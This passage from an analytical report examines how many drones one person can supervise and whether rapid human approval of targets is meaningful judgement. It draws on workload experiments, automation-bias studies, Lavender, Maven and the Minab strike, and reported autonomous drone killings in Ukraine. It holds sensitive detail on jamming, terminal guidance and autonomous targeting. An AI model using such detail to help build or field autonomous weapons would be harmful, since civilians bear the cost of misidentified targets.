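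Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The team collected data on 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because of rain. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

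About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed the commander overloaded, and eight of the 12 shifts included at least one such estimate. The worst period was 35 minutes on a day when visitors came to watch and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. Overload showed in 16 percent of the estimates from that period (70 of 432).

Of the 91 physical robots at the launch area that day, 74 were deployed while the visitors watched. The commander later deployed 103 different robots, but only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Simulated robots look much the same to the commander, so they are a fair test of some parts of the job, but they are easier to manage because they never get stuck behind one another as the real ones did.

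The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when hardly any robots were deployed. It happened mainly because the communications network kept failing and the team had to restart its software. Both commanders said afterwards that talking to other team members and choosing individual robots by hand added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when having to choose robots continually because the software could not be trusted to do it. The same commander recalled "flying blind" when issuing orders while the robots' reported positions were about half a minute out of date. The other did not feel that overload had ever affected performance.

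These results are encouraging about workload but much less informative about performance. Adams and colleagues could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so for the visual part of the score they used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Stress also appears to have raised some scores. More seriously, a commander who has not noticed a problem may have a comfortable workload score, like the idle operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. The study does not report how many problems the commanders missed or how long they took to respond.

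The commander also had help from other team members, who watched for safety hazards and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in the air. One person walked around the launch area "reviving" disabled drones. A force that copied this arrangement would need far more than one person for each swarm of 100 robots, even though only one would command it.

### Directing groups and judging targets

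The prepared plan that launched the swarm on the visitors' day contained eight group orders, so at that point the commander was in effect supervising eight activities, not 91 separate robots. This helps explain why the number of robots per person was much higher in the field exercise than in the laboratory. A person who can handle seven drones individually might handle seven groups of 15, or 105 drones, as long as the drones in each group can resolve most problems without that person's help.

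Giving many drones a shared order reduces the work of directing them more than the work of judging targets. If 15 drones search a street and find 15 vehicles, somebody may have to look at each one. The OFFSET commanders did not have to do this because a robot's camera read a printed tag and the software looked up whether the tag stood for a civilian or a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software would make more errors if it had to recognise real objects, and that it might increase the commander's workload.

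An operator who had to approve real targets would also need pictures of them. Adams and colleagues had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. The team expects that even a few video feeds would add to the workload.

Suppose that each of 100 machines finds one possible target every ten minutes, and that a person needs 30 seconds to judge each target. Every minute, the swarm then produces ten targets, which take one person five minutes to judge. Judging them all would take five people working without a break, or eight if each is busy no more than 70 percent of the time. One person might direct the swarm's movements, but each of the eight reviewers could cover only about 12 machines. This calculation, like the earlier one for 1,000 strikes an hour, shows how many reviewers are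 needed but not how good their decisions would be.

When a company or an army announces that one person can control 100 drones, the figure means little without a description of that person's job. Controlling that many is plausible for a commander who sets limits before launch and then directs groups of drones, but for someone who must examine every target, it is plausible only if targets are rare.

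### Sudden changes in the number of machines

Most estimates of fan-out assume that the number of machines stays the same. In combat, the number would change constantly as the enemy destroyed machines and commanders sent replacements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person supervising them.

Two online studies recruited a total of 34 participants from the general public in Britain and the United States. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to say which colour it was and rate their mental workload from one to seven. The first study, with 16 people, used between four and 20 drones and changed the number by no more than two from one clip to the next. The second, with 18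 people, used between eight and 24 and changed the number by as many as 16.

After small changes in swarm size, accuracy stayed about the same, but perceived workload depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk. Compared with people whose swarm had stayed the same size, those who had just watched a slightly smaller one generally found a given number of drones as easy or easier, and those who had just watched a slightly larger one found it as hard or harder. For example, 12 drones tended to feel like more work after 14 than after 10. Hunt and colleagues think that small increases help people adjust gradually, while some of the strain of a larger swarm persists after a small decrease.

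When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the differences in perceived workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved slightly after a decrease. Participants described these large changes as stressful or disorienting. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh, which removes the lingering effect of the previous clip.

The results suggest that if a jammer cuts off one operator and a colleague suddenly takes over 12 extra drones, the colleague is likely to make more mistakes at first, so it may be better to transfer the drones a few at a time. However, the differences were modest, and spotting a missing drone is a very simple task that software could do in practice. The studies also did not include giving orders or solving problems, which Hunt and colleagues expect to take up more of a real operator's time. The experimenters chose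 the range of four to 24 drones, so 24 is not a measured limit on how many one person can supervise.

### Ratios in use and in demonstrations

Reports of "swarms" in Ukraine are a poor guide to how many machines one person can supervise. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises the routine use of the word for large attacks by Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Drones that each fly to their own coordinates need no supervision in flight, however many are launched.

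One person controls several drones at once on some Ukrainian supply flights. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers each by hand only in the last minutes of its mission. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its cargo deliveries within a month, but it does not say how many drones each operator controls.

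As a rough estimate from the fan-out formula, one operator could handle six drones if each flew autonomously for 15 minutes and needed three minutes of manual control. Launching them one after another should help, because drones that arrived together would have to wait for the operator. Starting with cargo flights is also safer than starting with attacks, because a mistake in the final minutes may lose a box of supplies rather than kill the wrong people.

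Ukraine is moving towards similar ratios for attack drones. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) reported in August that the drone unit Lasar's Group was putting one pilot in charge of a raid by five bombers to save manpower. She describes autonomy that Ukraine is still building into its drones, so one to five is probably the ratio the unit is working towards rather than the norm in combat. Five drones per pilot is within the range of four to seven that Cummings and Mitchell's figures would suggest for the example.

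Drones that accompany crewed fighters are harder to supervise, because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly. Suppose that flying and fighting keep the pilot busy half the time, and that each drone still needs 30 seconds in every 330. The pilot could then supervise two drones without passing the 70 percent mark. In DARPA's example, four F-16s fly with four drones ahead of them, so each pilot would supervise only one. Pilots could supervise more drones if the drones were more capable, but a pilot under attack may have no time for any of them.

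Demonstrations have reached much higher ratios. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that at the last OFFSET exercise one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones, and one Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 machines. The Raytheon figure is hard to reconcile with the shifts that Adams and colleagues list, because the only shift with that many physical robots had two commanders. More recently, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) described software from the American company MSBAI that coordinates teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation.

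| System | People and machines | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV strike | Three to six people for one drone | Combat |
| All-uncrewed assault near Kharkiv, 2024 | One pilot for each machine | Combat |
| Ukrainian cargo drones, 2026 | One operator for a group of unstated size | Supply flights at the front |
| Lasar's Group, 2026 | One pilot for five bombers | Reported, but combat use unclear |
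| CODE, 2019 | A small team for six real and up to 14 simulated drones | Test range |
| OFFSET, 2021 | One operator for 160 or 174 machines, some simulated | Exercise with printed tags as targets |
| GURU, 2026 | Software for 200 simulated aircraft | Simulation |

Time explains only part of the gap between the combat and demonstration figures. The OFFSET robots faced wind, obstacles and a failing network, but no enemy tried to jam them or disguise targets. The higher ratios also overstate how many people an army would save by adopting them. A single pilot for five bombers replaces five pilots, but people still have to arm, launch and repair all five aircraft.

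## Whether rapid approval still counts as judgement

A person who supervises more machines has less time for each decision. If one pilot supervises five bombers that reach their targets within the same minute, the pilot has 12 seconds for each target. That is long enough to press a button, but the approval protects people on the ground only if the pilot would have refused a bad target.

### What an approver needs

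Boardman and McNeish describe the work of a NATO research group that asks for people to make informed choices early enough to influence the system. Longo (2026) adds that people must be able to contest what the system does, in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on people working with drone swarms in disasters. Longo warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical way to interrupt the system or dissent. Together, these ideas suggest a test with five conditions.

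| Condition | What the person needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about this target, some of it independent of the software's conclusion | The screen shows a score and a box around a vehicle |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and check anything doubtful | Another 20 targets are waiting |
| Competence | Knowledge of such targets and of the software's usual mistakes | In training, the software was always right |
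| Freedom to refuse | Authority to say no without having to prove the software wrong | A superior wants to know why the strike rate has dropped |
| A way to stop the attack | A control that works before the weapon hits | Jamming has cut the link |

An approval that fails any of these conditions is mostly a formality, because the person either would not notice a bad target or could not act on their doubts. No fixed number of seconds satisfies the time condition. Ten seconds may be plenty to assess a warship alone on the open sea, but an afternoon does not help someone assess a building if every available file is out of date.

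### The Patriot cases

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired. The British defence ministry's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

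Ten days later, Patriot software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not mean for it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed the Patriot to counter. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its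 alarms would have been false.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, emphasised expertise in *Patriot Wars* (2017). People are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in on the rare occasions it fails, and crews with only brief training are worse at it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and a control that worked, but they lacked good information and the right training, and they believed a missile was about to kill them.

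### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. GZERO Media describes it as trusting a fast, confident system more than a slow, sceptical human. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid that was usually right missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments contradicted them.

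A person reviewing drone targets could make either kind of error. They might approve a tractor as a target because the software has labelled it a rocket launcher, or overlook people beside a real launcher because the software has not marked them.

The largest experiment on a military task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. How far people relied on the AI system also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the system was described.

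A short course on AI could therefore turn wary novices into users who trust the software too much. This is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public whose decisions put no lives at risk. Officers may be more careful than these participants, or less careful if they have gone a week without sleep.

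Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when software makes fewer of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. If reviewers miss bad targets at the same rates, they would approve 16 of the 100 errors in a set of 1,000 proposals. If better software made only ten errors in 1,000 proposals, they would approve three. The better software would still cause fewer wrong strikes, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of its mistakes, so an army should not assume that they detect errors at the same rate as they did with the old version.

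### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli military software that helped identify people in Gaza as possible targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had identified about 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then let officers rely on its lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was whether the person was a man.

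The Cove reports that the Israeli military, in its reply, acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military said that its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". The Cove treats the number of seconds, the error rate and the length of the list as disputed. It argues that even if the military is right, its procedure was not documented well enough to withstand independent review.

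If the officers' account is accurate, the approvals failed the test more clearly for lack of information than for lack of time. A 10 percent error rate in a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would catch the error if a woman had been listed, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian, however long the officer looked.

The haste probably came from a demand for more targets each day, not from a shortage of staff. Reviewing 37,000 names for 200 seconds each, instead of 20, would take about 2,060 hours, which ten officers working eight hours a day could finish in 26 days. An army at war could have spared ten officers. Peter Layton, cited in The Cove, thinks such software encourages "action bias" as well as automation bias, and favours easy targets and whatever is easy to quantify.

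### AI-assisted targets in Iran

In 2026, US forces hit targets in Iran faster than forces in any other recent campaign. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that Israel hit about half as many in the opening days of its Gaza campaign. US forces hit 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as ten times what they could have managed before Maven. After three weeks, the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives a total of over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

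In Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, critics said human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp. The pace alone does not prove this. In one eight-hour day, a hundred reviewers could spend more than two hours on each of 340 targets, or 48 minutes on each of 1,000, and staff may have prepared many of the files long before the war. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how many they rejected. It declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how US forces used Maven.

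More is known about one failure, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from 157 to at least 175, most of them children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the United States opened a formal investigation in March. The findings were still unpublished in October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted that AI's role remained unresolved. By then, a UN mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime.

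Most accounts of the Iran school strike blame old intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The Decoder, a note identified the building as a school, but it was missed in the targeting process. Reuters found the school in a search of Iranian business listings. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argue that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site already on file.

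Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a series of American errors that includes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) replies, in effect, that AI can amplify such failures without causing the original mistake, because it changes the conditions in which people exercise judgement. These positions are compatible, since bad data existed before Maven but a faster process uses more of it before anyone corrects it.

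Whether the software or an analyst proposed the school as a target hardly affects how useful human approval was. If the approver consulted the same database used to propose the target, the approval added no independent information. Ten minutes checking recent satellite pictures or a business directory might have saved the children, but an extra hour with that database would not have.

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, Maven's office and the contractor Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian use of a building from military use. Staff also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. Officials stress that commanders decide whether to strike.

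Evidence on whether such software makes targeting more accurate is old and mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the fall in bad weather is a reason to check performance under each set of conditions. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The software may not have caused the rise, since the pace and purpose of the strikes may also have changed.

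### From target lists to drone formations

Lavender and Maven propose targets to people, who can then attack with any weapons they have, crewed or uncrewed. Both systems are relevant to uncrewed forces because orchestration software also proposes targets for people to approve. A person who approves a proposal every 30 seconds is in much the same position as an officer working through a list of suggested targets.

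A drone's camera can show the approver the target as it is now, which a database may not. A live picture of Minab would probably have shown a school. But a moving truck leaves the approver far less time for review than a building on a list does. Ukraine's record of more than 257,000 drone hits in October works out at about 8,300 a day, some 24 times the average in Iran, though pilots still choose or confirm most of those targets individually.

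Drones also send commanders more information than they can absorb. The evidence here comes from professional assessments rather than measurements. Vanderostyne (2026), in *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?*, published by a NATO-accredited air power centre, considers cognitive overload from too much data a critical risk. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that noisy data and short deadlines can cloud commanders' decisions. Kunertova thinks AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation rather than creating a new kind of weakness. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Key Findings and Recommendations to NATO Mountain Warfare Units* recommends that commanders and staff, as well as drone operators, train in managing flows of information. Junior officers need this training too, since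 *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* finds that drones in Ukraine have moved authority down to them.

A headquarters with 40 live video feeds and four analysts can give each feed six minutes of attention an hour. Software therefore has to pick out the moments worth watching, and the commander who approves a strike sees only that selection. Longo points out that the information on such a commander's screen has been filtered, scored and ranked before anyone looks at it. To meet the condition on information, the commander must at least be able to open the original video and see what happened just before and after the clip.

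The US Army War College's exercises suggest that having more time does not prevent automation bias either. The team that deferred to Donovan's flawed plan had half an hour, rather than 20 seconds. Wilcox and Metcalf report that organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of what earlier experiments had shown. It turned to the software as soon as the rules allowed, and its attachment to the plan nearly made it lose the game. But in the other exercise, the students' final policy was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so people sometimes overrule it. Neither exercise compared similar teams with and without AI under controlled conditions.

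### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Training with deliberate errors has some of the best experimental support. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some people to failures of an automated aid while they learned to run a simulated plant. These people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who were only warned about failures, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback on each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards. People also raised more false alarms, which for a reviewer would mean refusing more good targets.

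Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures what they miss. A drone headquarters could do the same. If it slipped 20 pictures of civilian vehicles into a shift's proposals and the reviewer approved 12, the commander would know that the reviews were close to worthless. Engineers would have to ensure that approving a test picture could never launch a weapon. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend a simpler version, in which planners deliberately break AI models in training to see for themselves where the models fail.

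Displays of uncertainty have also worked in a laboratory. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006 that pilots in a simulator handled ice on the aircraft better when they could see an automated aid's confidence level from moment to moment. In The Cove's imagined strike, the officer sees a confidence score of 0.94. If the software is well calibrated, about six in every 100 targets with that score are wrong. But the score reflects only the data the software has. A system that relied on the old file on Minab could have identified the school as a military site with high confidence, so a display should also give the date and origin of the evidence.

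Sampling means examining a random selection of targets in depth to estimate the error rate for all of them. If reviewers check 300 targets and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. That is useful, but an error rate of 1 percent would still mean 130 wrong targets out of 13,000. Sampling also cannot determine how many wrong targets an army should accept. According to the officers, the army's check on Lavender found an error rate of about 10 percent, and the army went ahead with the system.

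Slower review for riskier targets is sensible but little tested. The Cove proposes that a second person authorise such strikes, that the operator read out the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. Staff would flag recommendations based on doubtful data, and a legal officer would ask five set questions, the last being what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six per question. The Cove offers these procedures as drafts for units to try.

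Risk-based review also depends on recognising which targets are risky. A school that the database lists as a military compound may go into the fast queue. Experts quoted by The Decoder suggest that an automated check of every target against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The changes to Maven are based on similar reasoning, but the Pentagon has published no results showing whether they work.

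Records of refusals take little effort to keep but are easy to misread. A reviewer who approves 499 targets out of 500 may be careless, or may have very good software. Test pictures can help distinguish these cases, because a careful reviewer will reject most of the planted errors. Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy, and those students made fewer errors of automation bias.

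If a headquarters asks officers to justify only their refusals, however, other officers learn to approve, and the records weaken the freedom to refuse that they were meant to protect. Asking for reasons for a random selection of approvals as well would put the same pressure on approving as on refusing. No published trial seems to have tested this, or any of the other remedies, on people who approve real strikes.

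## Whether limits set in advance hold in combat

Jamming can stop even a careful approval from reaching a drone, so Petraeus and Flanagan's doctrine depends on machines staying within their preset limits when nobody is watching. Experience in Ukraine is beginning to test whether they do, though the public evidence is limited.

### How jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses to receive commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer beside the target has an advantage over a distant pilot. Suppose a truck carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and nothing blocks either signal. When the drone is 100 metres from the truck and 5 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the link in the last seconds of the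 dive, when the pilot most needs it.

Crews can avoid jamming by flying the drone on a fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Crews can also let software finish the attack. On Russia's Molniya, a small foam-and-plywood aircraft, the operator marks a target, and simple software follows whatever moving object stands out by contrast in the camera picture, even if the link fails. The software does not classify the object, so it cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

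CSIS writes that every version of the Molniya now in mass production has some such function. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated munition, costs about $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

To choose targets by itself, a drone that already has a camera and guidance software needs only different software and a better computer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Removing its radio also leaves defenders with no transmissions to detect. Developers are still working on such drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a Russian group had been using Anthropic's coding tool to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of FPV drones.

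### What terminal guidance achieves

Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a person has chosen the target. The best-known figures for its effect come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to the report, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, autonomous navigation over the last 100 to 1,000 metres raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

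An increase that large is plausible if most failures happen near the target. If 80 percent of drones get within a few hundred metres of the target, and 20 percent of those hit it under manual control, the overall success rate is 16 percent. If software raises the hit rate among those drones to 90 percent, the overall rate becomes 72 percent. But the comparison would overstate the software's benefit if crews kept their few guided drones for easy targets, such as vehicles in the open, or if the best crews received them first.

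Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 percent, according to an estimate by Bondar reported in Breaking Defense. It is unclear how close Ukraine came. In mid-2026 Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, described adoption as widespread, but Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate from March implied it was still rare.

These success rates also count hits on whatever the pilot marked, whether or not it was a lawful target. Terminal guidance leaves that decision to a person, but the decision can go out of date. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, enough time for someone to walk 50 metres. If the same drone flew 50 kilometres and chose its own target, the last human decision would be half an hour old by the time it struck.

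### The reported killings

#### The test near Bakhmut

The earliest reported killings by autonomous drones took place around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist at a press event about a test of ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and says the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without further human input.

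Nobody watched the attack through the drones' own cameras. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and that the result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The usual figure of two deaths is therefore inferred from what those pilots saw. That figure comes from one man who, according to Small Wars Journal, is now building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

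Those rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Ukrainian crews use terminal guidance every day, so the August article in Small Wars Journal must be wrong to say that Ukraine prohibits any AI in that stage.

Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test shows little about whether machines keep to limits, because these drones had hardly any. Their instructions were to destroy everything they found in the chosen area. No account establishes whether the drones stayed inside it or whether the two soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender.

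#### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented drone built to choose its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. In May 2025, Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* described a new munition that was probably the V2U. It had first appeared over the Sumy region that February.

The strongest evidence of the V2U's autonomy is that an operator could not have steered the later drones. CSIS found that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, while those from October and November had no modem or any other external link. The later drones' computers were also powerful enough to run recognition software.

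In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group chose its own target. That gives the incident too much weight, because V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. If no operator did, this is the clearest reported case of machines departing from their commander's plan.

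#### Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarise a New York Times investigation of the attack.

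Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drone. It was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Such drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, and contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. Nvidia does not sell these in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could read code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone would attack, and could view its stored images of the terrain.

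They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station, where it would have picked out a propane tank by itself. The drone never reached a tank because, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

This evidence is better than the evidence for the Bakhmut test because several investigators examined hardware. Ukrainian officials also let reporters photograph the computers in two similar drones, though Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian abuses. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

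The deaths resulted from a person's decision to attack a petrol station in a city as well as from a machine's error. An accurate hit on a propane tank might have killed just as many people.

### Which drones count as fully autonomous

Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy, largely because they apply different standards. Bondar and Mande apply the strictest in their paper for CSIS on American policy. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) is also strict, treating functions such as target locking as steps towards a drone run fully by AI.

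| Source | Conclusion | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, on American policy | Nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is close | Given only a goal, the drone plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike |
| CSIS, on Russia | Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone | The drone has no operator link and selects targets on board |
| Meduza, on Zaporizhzhia | The drone was fully autonomous | A person chooses the site and the drone chooses what to hit there |
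| Institute for the Study of War | The AI revolution had not arrived by mid-2025 | AI runs the whole drone, beyond single tasks |

The later V2Us almost certainly meet the American directive's test of selecting and attacking targets without an operator, and so do Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters if his account is true. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software did. A government could therefore avoid the label "autonomous weapon" by describing its targets broadly enough that a person counts as having selected them.

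Both sides have probably used autonomous weapons by the directive's standard, Russia repeatedly and Ukraine at least once. Most strikes still do not involve such weapons. According to Meduza, as of August 2026 armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that people had chosen.

### How limits fail

A machine can follow its orders exactly and still attack something its commander meant to protect, because it can apply a limit only to what its sensors and software report.

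How often a drone attacks the wrong vehicle depends on where it searches as well as on its software. Suppose the software recognises 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road near the front with 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the drone would attack 90 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle. On a road through a town with ten military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would attack nine military vehicles and ten civilian ones. With the same software, civilian vehicles would make up about 1 percent of those attacked on the first road and more than half on the second.

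An attacker fooled by a decoy tank usually loses only a drone. The decoy does more harm if the enemy puts it beside an occupied house, because a machine that attacks anything resembling a tank will attack there every time.

Civilians can arrive after launch. In the earlier corridor example, the commander might know at 4 a.m. that the road is empty, but a bus could drive the corridor's whole 8 kilometres in about ten minutes. An instruction to abort if civilians appear works only if the software recognises the bus.

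**Surrendering or wounded soldiers.** In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing to its camera, and the pilot led him to Ukrainian lines. Guidance like the Molniya drone's would have kept following him as a moving shape. Software could learn common gestures of surrender, but a badly wounded soldier may make none, and soldiers might copy the gestures to protect themselves while advancing.

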